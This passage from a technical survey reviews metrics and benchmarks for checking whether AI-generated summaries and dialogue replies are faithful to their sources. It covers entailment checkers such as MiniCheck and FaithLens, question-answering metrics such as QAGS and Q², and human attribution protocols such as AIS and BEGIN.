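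Splitting also works less well when support is spread over several source sentences. George Harrison's age at the release of "Wonderwall Music" follows from his date of birth and the album's release date. If those dates are in different sentences, neither sentence entails his age, so both should score low and the maximum will be low too. Using pairs of sentences helps only sometimes, because SummaC groups sentences 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, and never checks sentences 2 and 3 together. The gain from pairs was at most a point in the table, perhaps because news summaries, particularly those from CNN/DailyMail, often follow single sentences closely.

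Entailment models also share some of the weakness of word-overlap metrics. *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (2024) examined errors that an NLI-based metric missed in summaries of scientific papers and government reports. Many were in sentences that shared most of their words with the source but had a few different words, such as a negation, that changed the meaning.

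### MiniCheck: facts that need several sentences

Tang, Laban and Durrett designed *MiniCheck* (2024) for claims whose support is spread across several sentences. In one of their examples, an interview about air travel, Lin says that some airlines will blame factors outside their control, like weather and labour problems. Trippler replies "Weather, I understand" but insists that airlines can control their labour problems. A summary says that some airlines consider both factors beyond their control, but that experts disagree. The summary makes four assertions, two about what airlines say and two about what experts dispute. The assertion that experts dispute the weather excuse is wrong, because Trippler accepts it. To find this error, a checker has to consider each assertion separately and read Trippler's reply together with Lin's remark.

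Existing training data had few such cases, so Tang and colleagues used language models to write some. Their first method, "claim to doc", starts from a human-written claim, which GPT-3.5 splits into single facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination, just as Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date would support the claim about his age. GPT-4 then writes a document that includes all these sentences and so supports the claim, followed by versions that each leave out one of the sentences. For each of these versions, GPT-4 must confirm that the affected fact no longer follows from its remaining sentence and the other facts.

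Merging the facts in different combinations gives more examples. For a claim made of facts A and B, the labels are:

| Document | A alone | B alone | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | supported | supported | supported |
| One of A's two sentences missing | unsupported | supported | unsupported |
| One of B's two sentences missing | supported | unsupported | unsupported |

Either of a fact's two sentences can be left out, so a two-fact claim can yield one complete document and four incomplete ones, or up to 15 labelled pairs. The same claim appears with both labels, so the checker can't predict the label from the claim's wording alone. FactCC's rules change the sentence and leave the document as it is, whereas this method keeps the claim and removes its support, which is closer to an extrinsic hallucination.

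GPT-4's documents may not resemble real ones, so a second method, "doc to claim", starts from human-written documents. It cuts each document into three chunks, and GPT-4 summarises each chunk in one sentence. The method then deletes the chunk's sentences one at a time and checks which facts in the summary sentence the remaining text still supports. It also compares each summary sentence with the other two chunks, which may support parts of it indirectly. In both methods, the labels depend on a language model's judgment, so the training data will contain some of its mistakes.

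The two methods produced 14,000 examples. Tang and colleagues added 21,000 from ANLI, an NLI dataset, choosing examples that NLI models had misclassified during its collection. Their best checker, MiniCheck-FT5, is a 770-million-parameter Flan-T5 language model trained on this mixture. It takes a document and a single sentence and outputs a score between 0 and 1. To score a whole summary, users must choose how to combine the sentence scores.

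### LLM-AggreFact

To test MiniCheck on more than news summaries, Tang and colleagues combined ten existing datasets into LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark with about 13,000 test examples, each with a document, a claim and a human label. Two of the datasets come from TofuEval, for which six language models summarized particular topics in interviews (MediaSum) and meetings (MeetingBank). Linguists labelled every sentence of these summaries.

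The table gives balanced accuracy for MiniCheck-FT5, GPT-4 and AlignScore, the strongest earlier specialised checker. AlignScore has 355 million parameters and was trained on 4.7 million examples.

| Dataset | What the claims are | AlignScore | MiniCheck-FT5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | News summaries | 52.4 | 69.9 | 66.7 |
| AggreFact-XSum | One-sentence news summaries | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.5 |
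| TofuEval-MediaSum | Summaries of interviews | 69.2 | 73.6 | 71.4 |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | Summaries of meetings | 72.6 | 77.3 | 79.9 |
| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences with citations | 66.0 | 72.2 | 80.4 |
| Reveal | Steps in a model's reasoning | 85.3 | 86.2 | 87.8 |
| ClaimVerify | Answers from AI search engines | 69.6 | 74.6 | 67.6 |
| FactCheck-GPT | Single facts from model answers | 74.3 | 74.7 | 79.9 |
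| ExpertQA | Answers to experts' questions | 58.3 | 59.0 | 59.2 |
| LFQA | Long answers based on documents | 84.5 | 85.2 | 83.1 |
| Average | | 70.4 | 74.7 | 75.3 |

MiniCheck-FT5's average score is within a point of GPT-4's, and it scores higher than GPT-4 on four datasets. Checking the whole test set cost $0.24 with MiniCheck-FT5 and $107 with GPT-4. The training data made a large difference. The same Flan-T5 model averaged only 61.4% when Tang and colleagues trained it on all of ANLI without their own examples.

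On this benchmark, SummaC's simple version averaged 67.9% and SummaC-Conv 62.1%, reversing their order in Laban and colleagues' tests, where SummaC-Conv was 2.3 points better. Tang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 for both versions without tuning it for each dataset, and most of the texts were not news summaries. Either change could explain the reversal. The layer in SummaC-Conv that was trained on FactCC's edited news sentences may not suit other kinds of text.

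Tang and colleagues also tested whether it helps to split each claim into single facts and accept the claim only if the source supports every fact. This applies the minimum rule within a sentence. Splitting raised GPT-4's average by 0.3 points and AlignScore's by 1.1, but lowered MiniCheck-FT5's by 1.4. It also multiplies the cost by two to four, so they advise against it unless it clearly improves accuracy.

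None of the 18 systems tested scored above 60% on ExpertQA, which is not far above guessing. The task may be very hard, or many of its labels may be wrong.

### Errors in the benchmark's labels

*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) studies how metrics behave on LLM-AggreFact. Godbole and Jia assume that the human labels are accurate and list this as a limitation. They suggest looking for doubtful labels in examples where a strong metric disagrees with the annotators. Seo, Han and colleagues carried out a search of this kind in *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025).

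They drew a sample from LLM-AggreFact, which by then had an eleventh part (RAGTruth), and from three other benchmarks. After filtering out claims too vague to check and claims that nearly copied the document, they had 1,749 examples. Four language models judged each one and explained their reasoning. Two of the paper's authors then reviewed the 344 examples where at least one model disagreed with the human label and three language-model judges approved of its reasoning. They concluded that 117 had the wrong label, 159 were ambiguous, and the language model was wrong on the other 68.

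Some of the ambiguous cases depend on a single word. The bookmaker Paddy Power deleted a tweet about Newcastle United, and its spokesperson said, "It was a joke, and no offense was meant." Readers would disagree about whether this supports a summary's claim that the company apologised.

Wrong and ambiguous labels make up 16% of the sample. Seo and colleagues warn that this share doesn't apply to the full benchmarks, because they had filtered and balanced the examples. In AggreFact-CNN, cleaning reduced the number of unsupported claims from 47 to 21 and raised the number of supported claims from 47 to 62.

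Cleaning the labels changed the ranking of checkers. Seo and colleagues used macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the supported and unsupported labels. A newer MiniCheck with 7 billion parameters scored 73.4 on the original labels, second among nine systems. Its score rose to 81.2 on the cleaned labels, but it fell to fifth, while OpenAI's o1 went from 72.7 to 85.4.

Part of this shift may come from how Seo and colleagues chose examples to inspect. Annotators saw an example only if at least one of four language models disagreed with its label, so every correction moved a label towards a model's judgement. Wrong labels that all four models accepted stayed in the data. The annotators also read the model's reasoning, and their instructions encouraged them to consult ChatGPT. Seo and colleagues left the four models out of the ranking to avoid favouring them, but other language models probably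 judge such cases similarly.

The scores on the 159 ambiguous examples also support this. Measured against the original labels, o1 got a macro-F1 of 9.4 and MiniCheck 30.9, while a coin toss would get about 50. Seo and colleagues suspect that benchmarks have different conventions for ambiguous cases. A simpler explanation is that a language model had already disagreed with the label of every example in this set, so similar models were bound to do badly.

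The study also found that adding nine worked examples to the prompt improved almost every language model's score, raising o1's from 85.4 to 88.7 on the cleaned labels. Tang and colleagues had prompted GPT-4 without examples, so MiniCheck's near tie with it may overstate how well the smaller model compares.

MiniCheck also performed poorly on claims that need several steps of reasoning. On CoverBench, which includes tables and other complex formats, it scored about 60, while o1 with examples scored over 75. To narrow the gap, Seo and colleagues made training claims by chaining facts from different Wikipedia pages. For example, one chain links the fact that computers can execute programs to a definition of "program" on another page. A claim that combines both facts is supported only if both pages are provided. Adding 25,200 such examples to ANLI data produced ClearCheck, an 8-billion-parameter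 checker, and raised the score on CoverBench from 58.5 to 66.0.

### FaithLens

*FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a checker that explains its verdicts. The checker is based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Its first training stage began with 35,554 examples taken from ANLI or produced with Tang and colleagues' methods. For each example, a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, wrote its reasoning, an explanation and a label.

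Three filters then removed about two thirds of these examples. The first discarded an example if DeepSeek's label differed from the original one. The second kept an example only if its explanation lowered the Llama model's perplexity on the correct label, meaning that the model gave that label a higher probability when the explanation was included. To keep the data varied, Si and colleagues then grouped it into ten clusters and took a typical example from each. The third filter kept a training example only if putting it in the prompt lowered the model's perplexity on at least five of those ten examples. They fine-tuned the Llama model on the 11,929 examples that remained.

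The first filter alone removed 14,258 examples, so DeepSeek disagreed with 40% of the labels. Some of these examples come from ANLI, which selected items that earlier models got wrong, and DeepSeek may have got them wrong too. Others have labels that depend on GPT-4's judgment and may be wrong. The filter discards both kinds, so it also removes difficult examples with correct labels.

The second stage used reinforcement learning on 16,714 harder examples. The model writes seven answers to each example, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. The score is a sum of three rewards, each 0 or 1:

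$$R = R_{\text{pred}} + R_{\text{exp}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

$R_{\text{pred}}$ is 1 if the verdict matches the label, and $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the answer has the required layout. $R_{\text{exp}}$ is 1 if an untrained copy of the Llama model gives the right verdict when given the document, the claim and the explanation. This rewards explanations that lead a weaker model to the right answer, but an explanation that did little more than state the right verdict could also earn the reward.

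Without reinforcement learning, FaithLens's average macro-F1 fell from 86.4 to 82.6, and without the filters it fell to 81.2. Removing only the explanation reward lowered the average by 0.7 points. As a judge, GPT-4.1 rated FaithLens's explanations at 90.4 out of 100, compared with 94.4 for GPT-5.2's. When people compared explanations for 120 examples, they found FaithLens's more informative than GPT-4o's in 47% of cases and less informative in 12%.

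Si and colleagues' main claim is that FaithLens outperforms GPT-5.2 and o3 on 12 tasks. They ran all three models themselves, using labels that Seo and colleagues had cleaned. The tasks are HoVer, a set of claims that need evidence from up to four Wikipedia articles, and the 11 parts of LLM-AggreFact. FaithLens averaged 86.4, GPT-5.2 86.1 and o3 82.1.

FaithLens convincingly beat o3, scoring higher on ten of the twelve tasks and tying on the other two. It performed about as well as GPT-5.2, which scored higher on seven tasks, while FaithLens scored higher on four and they tied on HoVer. FaithLens had the higher average mostly because of two tasks, the TofuEval meeting summaries (87.2 against 79.8) and AggreFact-XSum (79.0 against 72.7). After cleaning, each part of LLM-AggreFact has only about 90 examples, so chance alone could move either model's average by about a point. The two models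 differ much more clearly in cost, with FaithLens checking about 1,200 examples for $0.10 and GPT-5.2 for $15.30.

The comparison with older systems is less reliable. Si and colleagues took the scores of systems that Seo and colleagues had already tested from that paper. But the scores they print are lower than the averages of Seo and colleagues' published results for the same 12 tasks on cleaned labels:

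| System | Average printed in *FaithLens* | Average from Seo and colleagues' results |
|---|---|---|
| o1, no examples in the prompt | 76.8 | 84 |
| ClearCheck | 80.1 | 86 |
| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 80.7 | 85 |
| o1, nine examples in the prompt | not included | 90 |

The printed scores are close to those Seo and colleagues report for the labels before cleaning, so they may come from an earlier version of that paper. If the higher figures apply to the labels Si and colleagues used, FaithLens is about level with ClearCheck, and o1 with nine examples in its prompt is nearly four points ahead of both.

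## Checking by question and answer: QAGS for summaries and Q² for dialogue

Question-based metrics test an output one fact at a time. If an output is consistent with its source, a question that the output answers should get the same answer from the source. "When was Madonna born?" gets 1985 from the false reply but 1958 from the source. "Where does that singer come from?" gets Michigan from both the other reply and the source, provided the system reading the source can tell who the singer is. The questions therefore rank the two replies correctly, which word overlap did not.

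### QAGS

*Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, by Alex Wang, Kyunghyun Cho and Mike Lewis, turned this idea into a metric for news summaries called QAGS. It works in six steps:

1. A language-processing tool picks ten named entities and noun phrases from the summary to serve as answers.
2. A version of BART writes ten questions for each phrase.
3. A filter removes duplicates, very short questions and questions that the summary itself can't answer, then keeps the 20 most probable.
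4. A version of BERT answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the article. It answers by copying a span of text, or reports that there is no answer.
5. Word F1 compares the two answers.
6. The score is the mean over all questions.

If $X$ is the source, $Y$ the summary and $A(q, T)$ the answer that text $T$ gives to question $q$, then

$$\text{QAGS} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} F_1\big(A(q_i, X),\, A(q_i, Y)\big)$$

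In one of the paper's examples, an article reports that Usman Khan stabbed several people at Fishmongers' Hall in London, and that a member of the public sprayed him with a fire extinguisher. The summary calls him Faisal Khan, places the attack in a Cambridge University building and has him using the fire extinguisher as a weapon. The last column below applies the F1 formula to the answers, counting every word.

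| Question | Answer from the article | Answer from the summary | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the attacker have? | a large knife | a knife and a fire extinguisher | 0.44 |
| When did the attack take place? | Friday | Friday afternoon | 0.67 |
| What is the attacker's name? | Usman Khan | Faisal Khan | 0.50 |
| Where did the attack take place? | Fishmongers' Hall | Cambridge University building | 0 |

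The mean is 0.40. The wrong name scores 0.5 because the surname is right. F1 can also be 0 when both answers are correct but share no words. For example, when asked where some mummified ibises had been found, BERT answered "six separate catacombs" from the article and "ancient Egypt" from the summary.

On 235 CNN/DailyMail summaries, QAGS had a Pearson correlation of 0.545 with crowdworkers' consistency labels. The best of the nine baselines, a single-word overlap score called BLEU-1, reached 0.297, and the worst, ROUGE-2, the two-word version of ROUGE, reached 0.177. All nine compared the summary with a human-written one and did not use the article. On XSum, QAGS's correlation was only 0.175, against 0.132 for the best baseline. In Falke and colleagues' sentence-pair test, QAGS ranked 72.1% of pairs correctly and FactCC 70.0%, a difference of about eight pairs.

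Wang, Cho and Lewis examined 400 of the questions from XSum. BERT answered 32.5% of them incorrectly from the article. Another 8% got correct answers in different words, which F1 failed to match. Many of the low scores must therefore come from errors in the metric. Using a question-answering model that did better on a standard test did not improve the correlation with human labels, but asking more questions did. On CNN/DailyMail, the correlation rose from 0.416 with five questions to 0.545 with 20 and 0.579 with 50, probably because accidental errors average out.

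### What Q² changed for dialogue

Honovich, Choshen and colleagues (2021), in *Q²*, adapted the pipeline to chatbots' replies, a year before the same first author published *TRUE*.

Q² uses an NLI model to compare answers instead of counting shared words. If a reply says that the Red Hot Chili Peppers formed in "LA" and the source says "Los Angeles", word F1 is 0. Q² attaches each answer to the question "Where were the Red Hot Chili Peppers formed?" and uses the NLI model to check whether the source's version entails the reply's. Identical or entailed answers score 1, while a contradiction or a question with no answer in the source scores 0. If the NLI model returns neutral, Q² uses word F1 instead.

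To ignore opinions, Q² discards questions that have "I" or "you" as the subject or contain "my" or "your". If no questions remain after filtering, the NLI model compares the whole reply with the source and gives 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. This happened for about 6–8% of the replies chosen for testing, but for around 20% of randomly sampled replies, which contain more small talk.

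The pronoun filter checks only the questions, so it can miss personal opinions in the answers. One chatbot called purple "my favorite color" and then correctly said that it lies between red and blue. Q² generated the question "What is purple?", which contains no pronoun, and took "my favorite color" as the answer to check. The answer found in the source was different, so Q² counted the opinion as a factual error.

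### Very acidic coffee

The choice of answer phrase determines which errors the metric can detect. In one conversation the source described coffee as slightly acidic, and the chatbot replied "coffee is very acidic. it has stimulating effects on humans." Q² selected "coffee" from the first sentence as the answer phrase and generated the question "What is very acidic?" The source describes nothing as very acidic, so the question had no answer and scored 0.

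Q² gave the right score because the question happened to include the wrong word, "very". Q² selects only named entities and noun phrases, so it could not have selected "very" itself. The first row below is the real question, and the other two are invented for comparison.

| Phrase chosen | Question | Answer from the source | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | What is very acidic? | none | 0 |
| coffee | What is acidic? | coffee | 1 |
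| very | How acidic is coffee? | slightly | 0 |

A question one word shorter would have missed the error. The third question would have located it exactly, but Q² never generates questions of that kind. High scores on the rest of the reply could also have hidden the error. If questions about "stimulating effects" and "humans" both scored 1, the mean would be 2/3, and the reply would pass a threshold of 0.5.

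The metric works best when the error is a noun phrase. In one example, the source described the giant panda as "a conservation reliant vulnerable species", but a chatbot said that pandas were "reliant on vulnerable species". Q² selected "vulnerable species" from the chatbot's response and generated the question "What are they reliant on?" The answer from the source was "conservation", and the mismatch between the two answers shows what the chatbot got wrong.

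### The Q² dataset and its results

Three of the paper's authors built a dataset to test the metric. They took replies by two chatbots, MemNet and dodecaDialogue, to conversations from *Wizard of Wikipedia*, and read each chatbot's replies until they had 150 inconsistent and 150 consistent ones. They chose inconsistent replies that were clear and coherent, with errors that were hard to catch, and skipped consistent replies that were only small talk. For each reply they selected, they also labelled the other chatbot's reply at the same point in the conversation, which brought the total to 1,088 replies.

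All three annotators labelled the same 100 replies, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.853. That is high, but they were colleagues who had designed the metric, so it doesn't show how well outsiders would agree. They marked 50.4% of MemNet's replies and 34.2% of dodecaDialogue's as inconsistent. Because they had searched for errors, these shares are a poor guide to how often either chatbot normally hallucinates.

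The table shows results at a threshold of 0.5 on the 600 replies selected first. Half of these are inconsistent, so accuracy and balanced accuracy are the same.

| Method | Accuracy | Inconsistent replies caught | Consistent replies accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q² | 77.3% | 86.7% | 67.9% |
| Q² with word F1 instead of NLI | 73.1% | 91.0% | 55.2% |
| NLI on the whole reply | 65.3% | 83.7% | 46.8% |

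Comparing answers with NLI helps mainly by accepting correct paraphrases. It also lets a few more errors through, and Q² still rejects about a third of consistent replies. Honovich and colleagues picked the threshold arbitrarily and note that tuning might improve these figures.

Q²'s 12-point lead over whole-reply NLI is weaker evidence that asking questions helps than it looks, because the NLI model was trained only on SNLI, a dataset of short sentence pairs. The SummaC experiments showed how much an entailment checker gains from better training data. *TRUE* later tested Q² against newer checkers on eleven datasets.

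The paper also simulated chatbots by mixing labelled replies so that between 5% and 25% were inconsistent. Q² ranked these systems almost perfectly, with a mean Spearman correlation of 0.98. But the test was also easy for Knowledge F1, which reached 0.88 despite doing much worse on single replies.

### QuestEval: asking in both directions

QAGS and Q² take their questions from the output, so they can't notice what the output leaves out. Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, added questions from the source. The precision score is essentially QAGS with different models. The recall score measures whether the summary $Y$ can answer questions $Q(X)$ about the source:

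$$\text{Recall} = \frac{\sum_{q \in Q(X)} W(q, X)\,\big(1 - P(\text{no answer} \mid Y, q)\big)}{\sum_{q \in Q(X)} W(q, X)}$$

The weight $W$ is the estimated probability that a question matters. A model learns to estimate it from the questions that human-written summaries answer. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

Recall gives credit for any answer, right or wrong. If the source says that Madonna was born in 1958, a summary that says 1985 still answers "When was Madonna born?" and gets full credit. Scialom and colleagues point out this weakness, but they measured recall this way because word F1 would give 0 to a correct answer in different words, such as "ACL" for "Association for Computational Linguistics".

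The table shows Pearson correlations with human ratings. SummEval contains rated CNN/DailyMail summaries from 16 systems. Relevance measures how well a summary selects the important content.

| Metric | SummEval, consistency | SummEval, relevance | XSum, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS | 0.204 | 0.091 | 0.175 |
| QuestEval, precision only | 0.465 | 0.222 | 0.327 |
| QuestEval, recall only | 0.305 | 0.376 | 0.139 |
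| QuestEval, both | 0.420 | 0.392 | 0.290 |

Precision alone measures consistency better than the full metric, whose second direction helps with relevance instead. The original QAGS result also transferred poorly. QAGS had scored 0.545 on summaries from a single system, but a reimplementation by Scialom and colleagues reached only 0.204 on SummEval, whose summaries come from the same news collection.

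### QAFactEval: which steps matter

In *QAFactEval*, Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested each step of the pipeline separately. They first found the combination of parts with the highest balanced accuracy (77.5%) on the validation data of the six SummaC datasets, then replaced one part at a time. The table shows the worst-performing replacement for each step.

| Step | Best choice | Worst alternative | Balanced accuracy after the swap |
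|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing answers | Noun phrases | Named entities only | 66.4% |
| Writing questions | BART trained on QA2D | T5 trained on SQuAD | 67.0% |
| Handling unanswerable questions | Filter and penalty | Neither | 67.4% |
| Comparing answers | A trained comparison model | Exact match | 68.4% |
| Answering from the source | Electra-large | UnifiedQA-base | 75.7% |

The filter drops questions that can't be answered from the summary. The penalty gives a score of 0 to questions that can't be answered from the source, even if the model's best guess matches the summary's answer. Without the penalty, a phrase that appears in the source in another context can match by accident.

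Fabbri and colleagues say that performance depends most on question generation and answerability, but their table shows that choosing and comparing answers matter about as much. The question-answering model makes little difference in the table, which fits the QAGS result. However, the same Electra model decided which questions were answerable in every version, so swapping the question-answering model only tested how well the other models worded their answers.

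On the test data, QAFactEval scored 77.8%, compared with 68.2% for QuestEval, the best earlier question-based metric. The average gain of 14% reported in the paper is this 9.6-point difference expressed in relative terms. An entailment (NLI) model applied sentence by sentence came much closer, at 75.7%. A combination of QAFactEval and SummaC-Conv, tuned on labelled examples, scored highest at 79.5%.

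The best question-writing model produced long questions that copied most of their wording from the summary. They averaged 17 words or word pieces, compared with about 10 for the other models, and were not the most fluent. For example, "What is Paul Merson not happy with to the England squad last week?" is ungrammatical, but it contains enough of the summary for a question-answering model to find the right passage. The more natural question "What is Paul Merson not happy with?" led to the wrong answer.

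### What the questions miss

The generated questions don't cover every error. *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization* (Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett, 2022) used summaries in which annotators had marked each wrong word. About 26% of those words lay outside the noun phrases and named entities from which QuestEval and QAFactEval generate questions. Phrases whose questions are filtered out also go unchecked.

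Checking by question and answer often misses errors in verbs. Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, ran Q² on a summary of an article about a man with measles. The article said that an inquest would open on Tuesday, but the summary said that it had already been "opened and adjourned". Q² generated a question about what had been opened and adjourned. The answer, "an inquest", matched the source, so Q² did not detect the wrong tense.

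According to the same summary, a post-mortem had failed to establish how the man caught measles, when it had actually failed to establish whether measles killed him. Q² generated the question "What failed to establish how he contracted measles?" The article had no answer to it, so Q² marked "a post-mortem examination" as wrong, although the examination took place. The summary's score of 1/5 was reasonable for a bad summary, but the individual marks were on the wrong words.

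Kamoi and colleagues found this to be a general problem. A question about one phrase includes other parts of the summary, along with any errors in them. In one dataset, 93% of QAFactEval's questions about inconsistent XSum summaries contained at least part of an extrinsic hallucination. The metric then marks correct phrases as wrong because their questions have no answer. Both question-based metrics were worse at finding the wrong phrases than a crude check of whether the summary's nouns, numbers, adjectives and pronouns occur anywhere in the article.

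When people wrote 2,186 questions of different lengths for 150 summaries, the metric located errors no better than it did with automatically generated questions. Long questions copied errors from the summaries, and short ones were often ambiguous. For example, if a summary correctly mentions heavy rain in Cambridgeshire and the article mentions rain in several counties, "Where was there heavy rain?" can have a different correct answer in the article.

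Copied errors do less harm to the verdict on the whole summary, since only an inconsistent summary has errors to copy. They can even help, as the coffee example shows. Kamoi and colleagues argue that a long question and its answer together restate nearly the whole sentence, so checking them is an indirect test of entailment, and they recommend testing entailment directly. This is a strong objection to the claim that the questions explain a score, but it counts less against the scores themselves, which were competitive with entailment on whole summaries.

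Cattan and colleagues also used questions but changed how the answers are checked. Their method generates a short question-answer pair for each relation between an event and a participant, such as "What has been opened? An inquest". A person or model then judges whether the source entails the statement that the pair makes. This check catches the wrong tense. In their data, 27% of verbs and event nouns had both supported and unsupported pairs.

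Averaging can also hide an error that the questions find, as it does with sentence scores. If one of 20 answers is wrong and the rest match, the mean is still 0.95. Taking the minimum instead would expose the error, but at the rate of wrong answers QAGS had on XSum, it would also reject almost every consistent summary.

### With language models, 2025 and 2026

*Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) describes QAGS and FEQA, a similar metric from the same year, as earlier approaches. It reports that checking individual claims has become more common with large language models. Newer question-based metrics use these models for some or all steps.

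*PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025) checks plain-language summaries of medical research. Writers of such summaries add definitions and background that the scientific abstract lacks. In the human-written summaries that You and Guo studied, 44% of sentences were such explanations, and the abstract could not directly support about two thirds of those. PlainQAFact first classifies each sentence as a simplified finding or an explanation. It checks findings against the abstract alone, and explanations against the abstract plus passages retrieved from medical textbooks and a clinical reference work. You and Guo tried using language models to pick answer phrases, but smaller trained models still write and answer the questions. Retrieval also changes the standard, because a true explanation can now pass without support from the abstract.

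*LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts for nearly the whole pipeline. A language model writes 4 to 10 question-answer pairs about the summary, including "how" and "why" questions, then answers the questions from the source or returns "UNANSWERABLE". A simple similarity measure compares the two answers to each question, and any pair with a similarity of 0.6 or below scores 0. The table gives Kendall correlations with human consistency ratings for the version that uses a 32-billion-parameter model and word matching.

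| Dataset | QuestEval | LongSumEval |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 0.567 | 0.683 |
| QAGS summaries, CNN/DailyMail | 0.173 | 0.293 |
| QAGS summaries, XSum | 0.182 | 0.203 |
| Scientific papers | 0.273 | 0.485 |
| Government reports | −0.182 | 0.030 |

The high SummEval figures are probably correlations between system averages, because sixteen systems make 120 pairs and the values for LongSumEval and QuestEval are both multiples of 1/120. If so, LongSumEval ordered seven more pairs correctly than QuestEval. The QAGS correlations are far lower, and they must be calculated over individual summaries because each collection's summaries come from a single system.

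Human evaluators judged about 4% of the answers to be wrong or unjustified refusals, compared with an error rate of 32.5% for QAGS on XSum, though the texts differ. Yet the correlation on XSum is hardly better than QuestEval's, which suggests that the remaining problem is not the answers but perhaps the choice of questions or the human labels. The evaluators also judged that only 60% of the question sets covered all the key aspects a summary should address.

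Checking by question and answer also helps correct summaries, because each failed question comes with the source's answer, which a model can use to revise the summary. Nguyen and colleagues did this for patent summaries with low consistency scores and raised the average score from 0.58 to 0.86. But they measured the improvement with the same metric that had supplied the corrections, so part of it may come from fitting the summaries to the questions. When they revised all their summaries of scientific papers, including the good ones, average consistency fell from 0.78 to 0.73.

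## Human judgments of attribution in dialogue: AIS and BEGIN

In dialogue, the human labels used to test a metric depend heavily on the annotators' instructions, because a single reply can combine a fact from the source with a greeting, an opinion and a guess. Rashkin and colleagues turned their "According to P" test into an annotation protocol called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS) and published the instructions.

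### The AIS protocol

The annotator first sees only the conversation and the system's reply, and decides whether everything in the reply is interpretable. For example, a small version of the T5 language model answered "ginger" when a user asked how the members of the rock band the Wildhearts had met, and annotators marked this as uninterpretable. Rashkin and colleagues hide the source at this stage because readers who can see it tend to fill in whatever a reply leaves unclear.

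If the reply passes, the annotator sees the source and decides whether it supports all the information in the reply. Earlier turns help establish what the reply means, as they did with George Harrison's age. A single unsupported detail makes the reply fail. In one example from the instructions, the source dates the opening of the New York subway to 1904. The answer "the subway was first opened in 1904" passes, but one that says "late 1904" fails.

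Annotators also ignore whether the reply answers the question. When a user asked in what era the British Invasion in music happened, a model listed the leading bands and gave no date. The reply passed because the source named the same bands.

The AIS score is the percentage of interpretable replies that pass the second step, so it can be high even when most of a system's replies are uninterpretable. Before any training on the task, the small T5 model scored 82.6% on QReCC, a set of conversational questions and answers. But only 43.0% of its answers were interpretable, so about 36% passed both steps. After training, it scored 87.9%, and 99.0% of its answers were interpretable, so 87% passed both.

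Nine paid annotators in Hyderabad learned the task over several rounds of feedback, and five of them judged each item. The table shows how well they agreed with each other.

| Task | Interpretable (alpha) | Attributable (alpha) | Attributable (pairs that agree) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in QReCC | 0.91 | 0.76 | 89% |
| Replies in *Wizard of Wikipedia* | 0.60 | 0.79 | 88% |
| CNN/DailyMail summaries | 0.46 | 0.69 | 89% |
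| Descriptions of tables | 0.84 | 0.74 | 92% |

This is good agreement for such a strict question, but the annotators agreed less well with experts. Two of the paper's authors labelled 50 QReCC answers and 50 summaries and settled their differences by discussion. The annotators' alpha against these expert labels for attribution was 0.54 for the answers and 0.61 for the summaries. Alpha for whether a summary was interpretable was −0.04, no better than chance.

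When the experts and annotators disagreed, the experts were usually stricter. For example, the annotators accepted an answer that John Mayer had created a charitable fund, but the experts rejected it because the source gave the creator's name only as "mayer". Some of the agreement among annotators therefore reflects shared leniency, which alpha cannot detect.

### Why conversation is harder to label

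Agreement on attribution was higher for conversations than for summaries, and experienced annotators needed 73 seconds for a conversational item and 264 for a summary. Conversations therefore look easier to annotate, but Rashkin and colleagues had chosen ones that suit the protocol. QReCC consists of questions and answers, and from *Wizard of Wikipedia* they used only replies to turns containing a question mark, to avoid small talk. They did not test AIS on chit-chat, where strict attribution can conflict with other things people want from a reply.

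Summaries take longer to judge because the source articles are long, but almost everything in a summary is a claim about the article. In dialogue, annotators also have to decide which parts of a reply need support.

Opinions are the most common problem, and the protocols treat them differently. *TRUE* ignores them, Q² tries to filter them out, and AIS counts them as unsupported. For example, one reply in the AIS instructions fails because it calls Louis XIV "a very good person", a judgment the source does not contain. A reply with no false statements can therefore be consistent by one standard and unattributable by another.

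Admissions of ignorance, such as "I'm not sure about that," are hard to pass or fail because they convey nothing that a source could support. If annotators fail them, a system loses credit for being honest about what it doesn't know, but if annotators pass them, a system could get a perfect score by never answering.

Earlier turns are another difficulty because AIS annotators use them to interpret a reply but not as evidence for it. When asked about the Verve's other albums, one model repeated a sentence from earlier in the conversation word for word. All five annotators marked the reply as unattributable because the document supplied for that turn did not contain it.

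That rule also penalizes reasonable references to earlier turns. In another conversation, one speaker says that everyone called Elvis Presley the king of rock and roll, and later compares him with Michael Jackson, the king of pop. The source for the later turn covers only Jackson. *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that keeps a list of claims from earlier turns and uses it to accept the later remark about Elvis.

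### BEGIN and its three labels

Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Groundedness in Dialogue Systems*, built a benchmark called BEGIN to test metrics on replies of this kind. Its final version contains 12,288 replies from four systems, based on GPT-2, T5 and BART. The systems learned from three corpora: *Wizard of Wikipedia*, CMU_DoG and TopicalChat, another collection of conversations between crowdworkers who had source texts to draw on. Three annotators gave each reply one of three labels:

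- Fully attributable: the source supports all the information in the reply.
- Not attributable: the reply contains something that the source cannot verify. This includes false statements, true additions, personal stories and opinions.
- Generic: the reply is too bland or vague to convey anything new.

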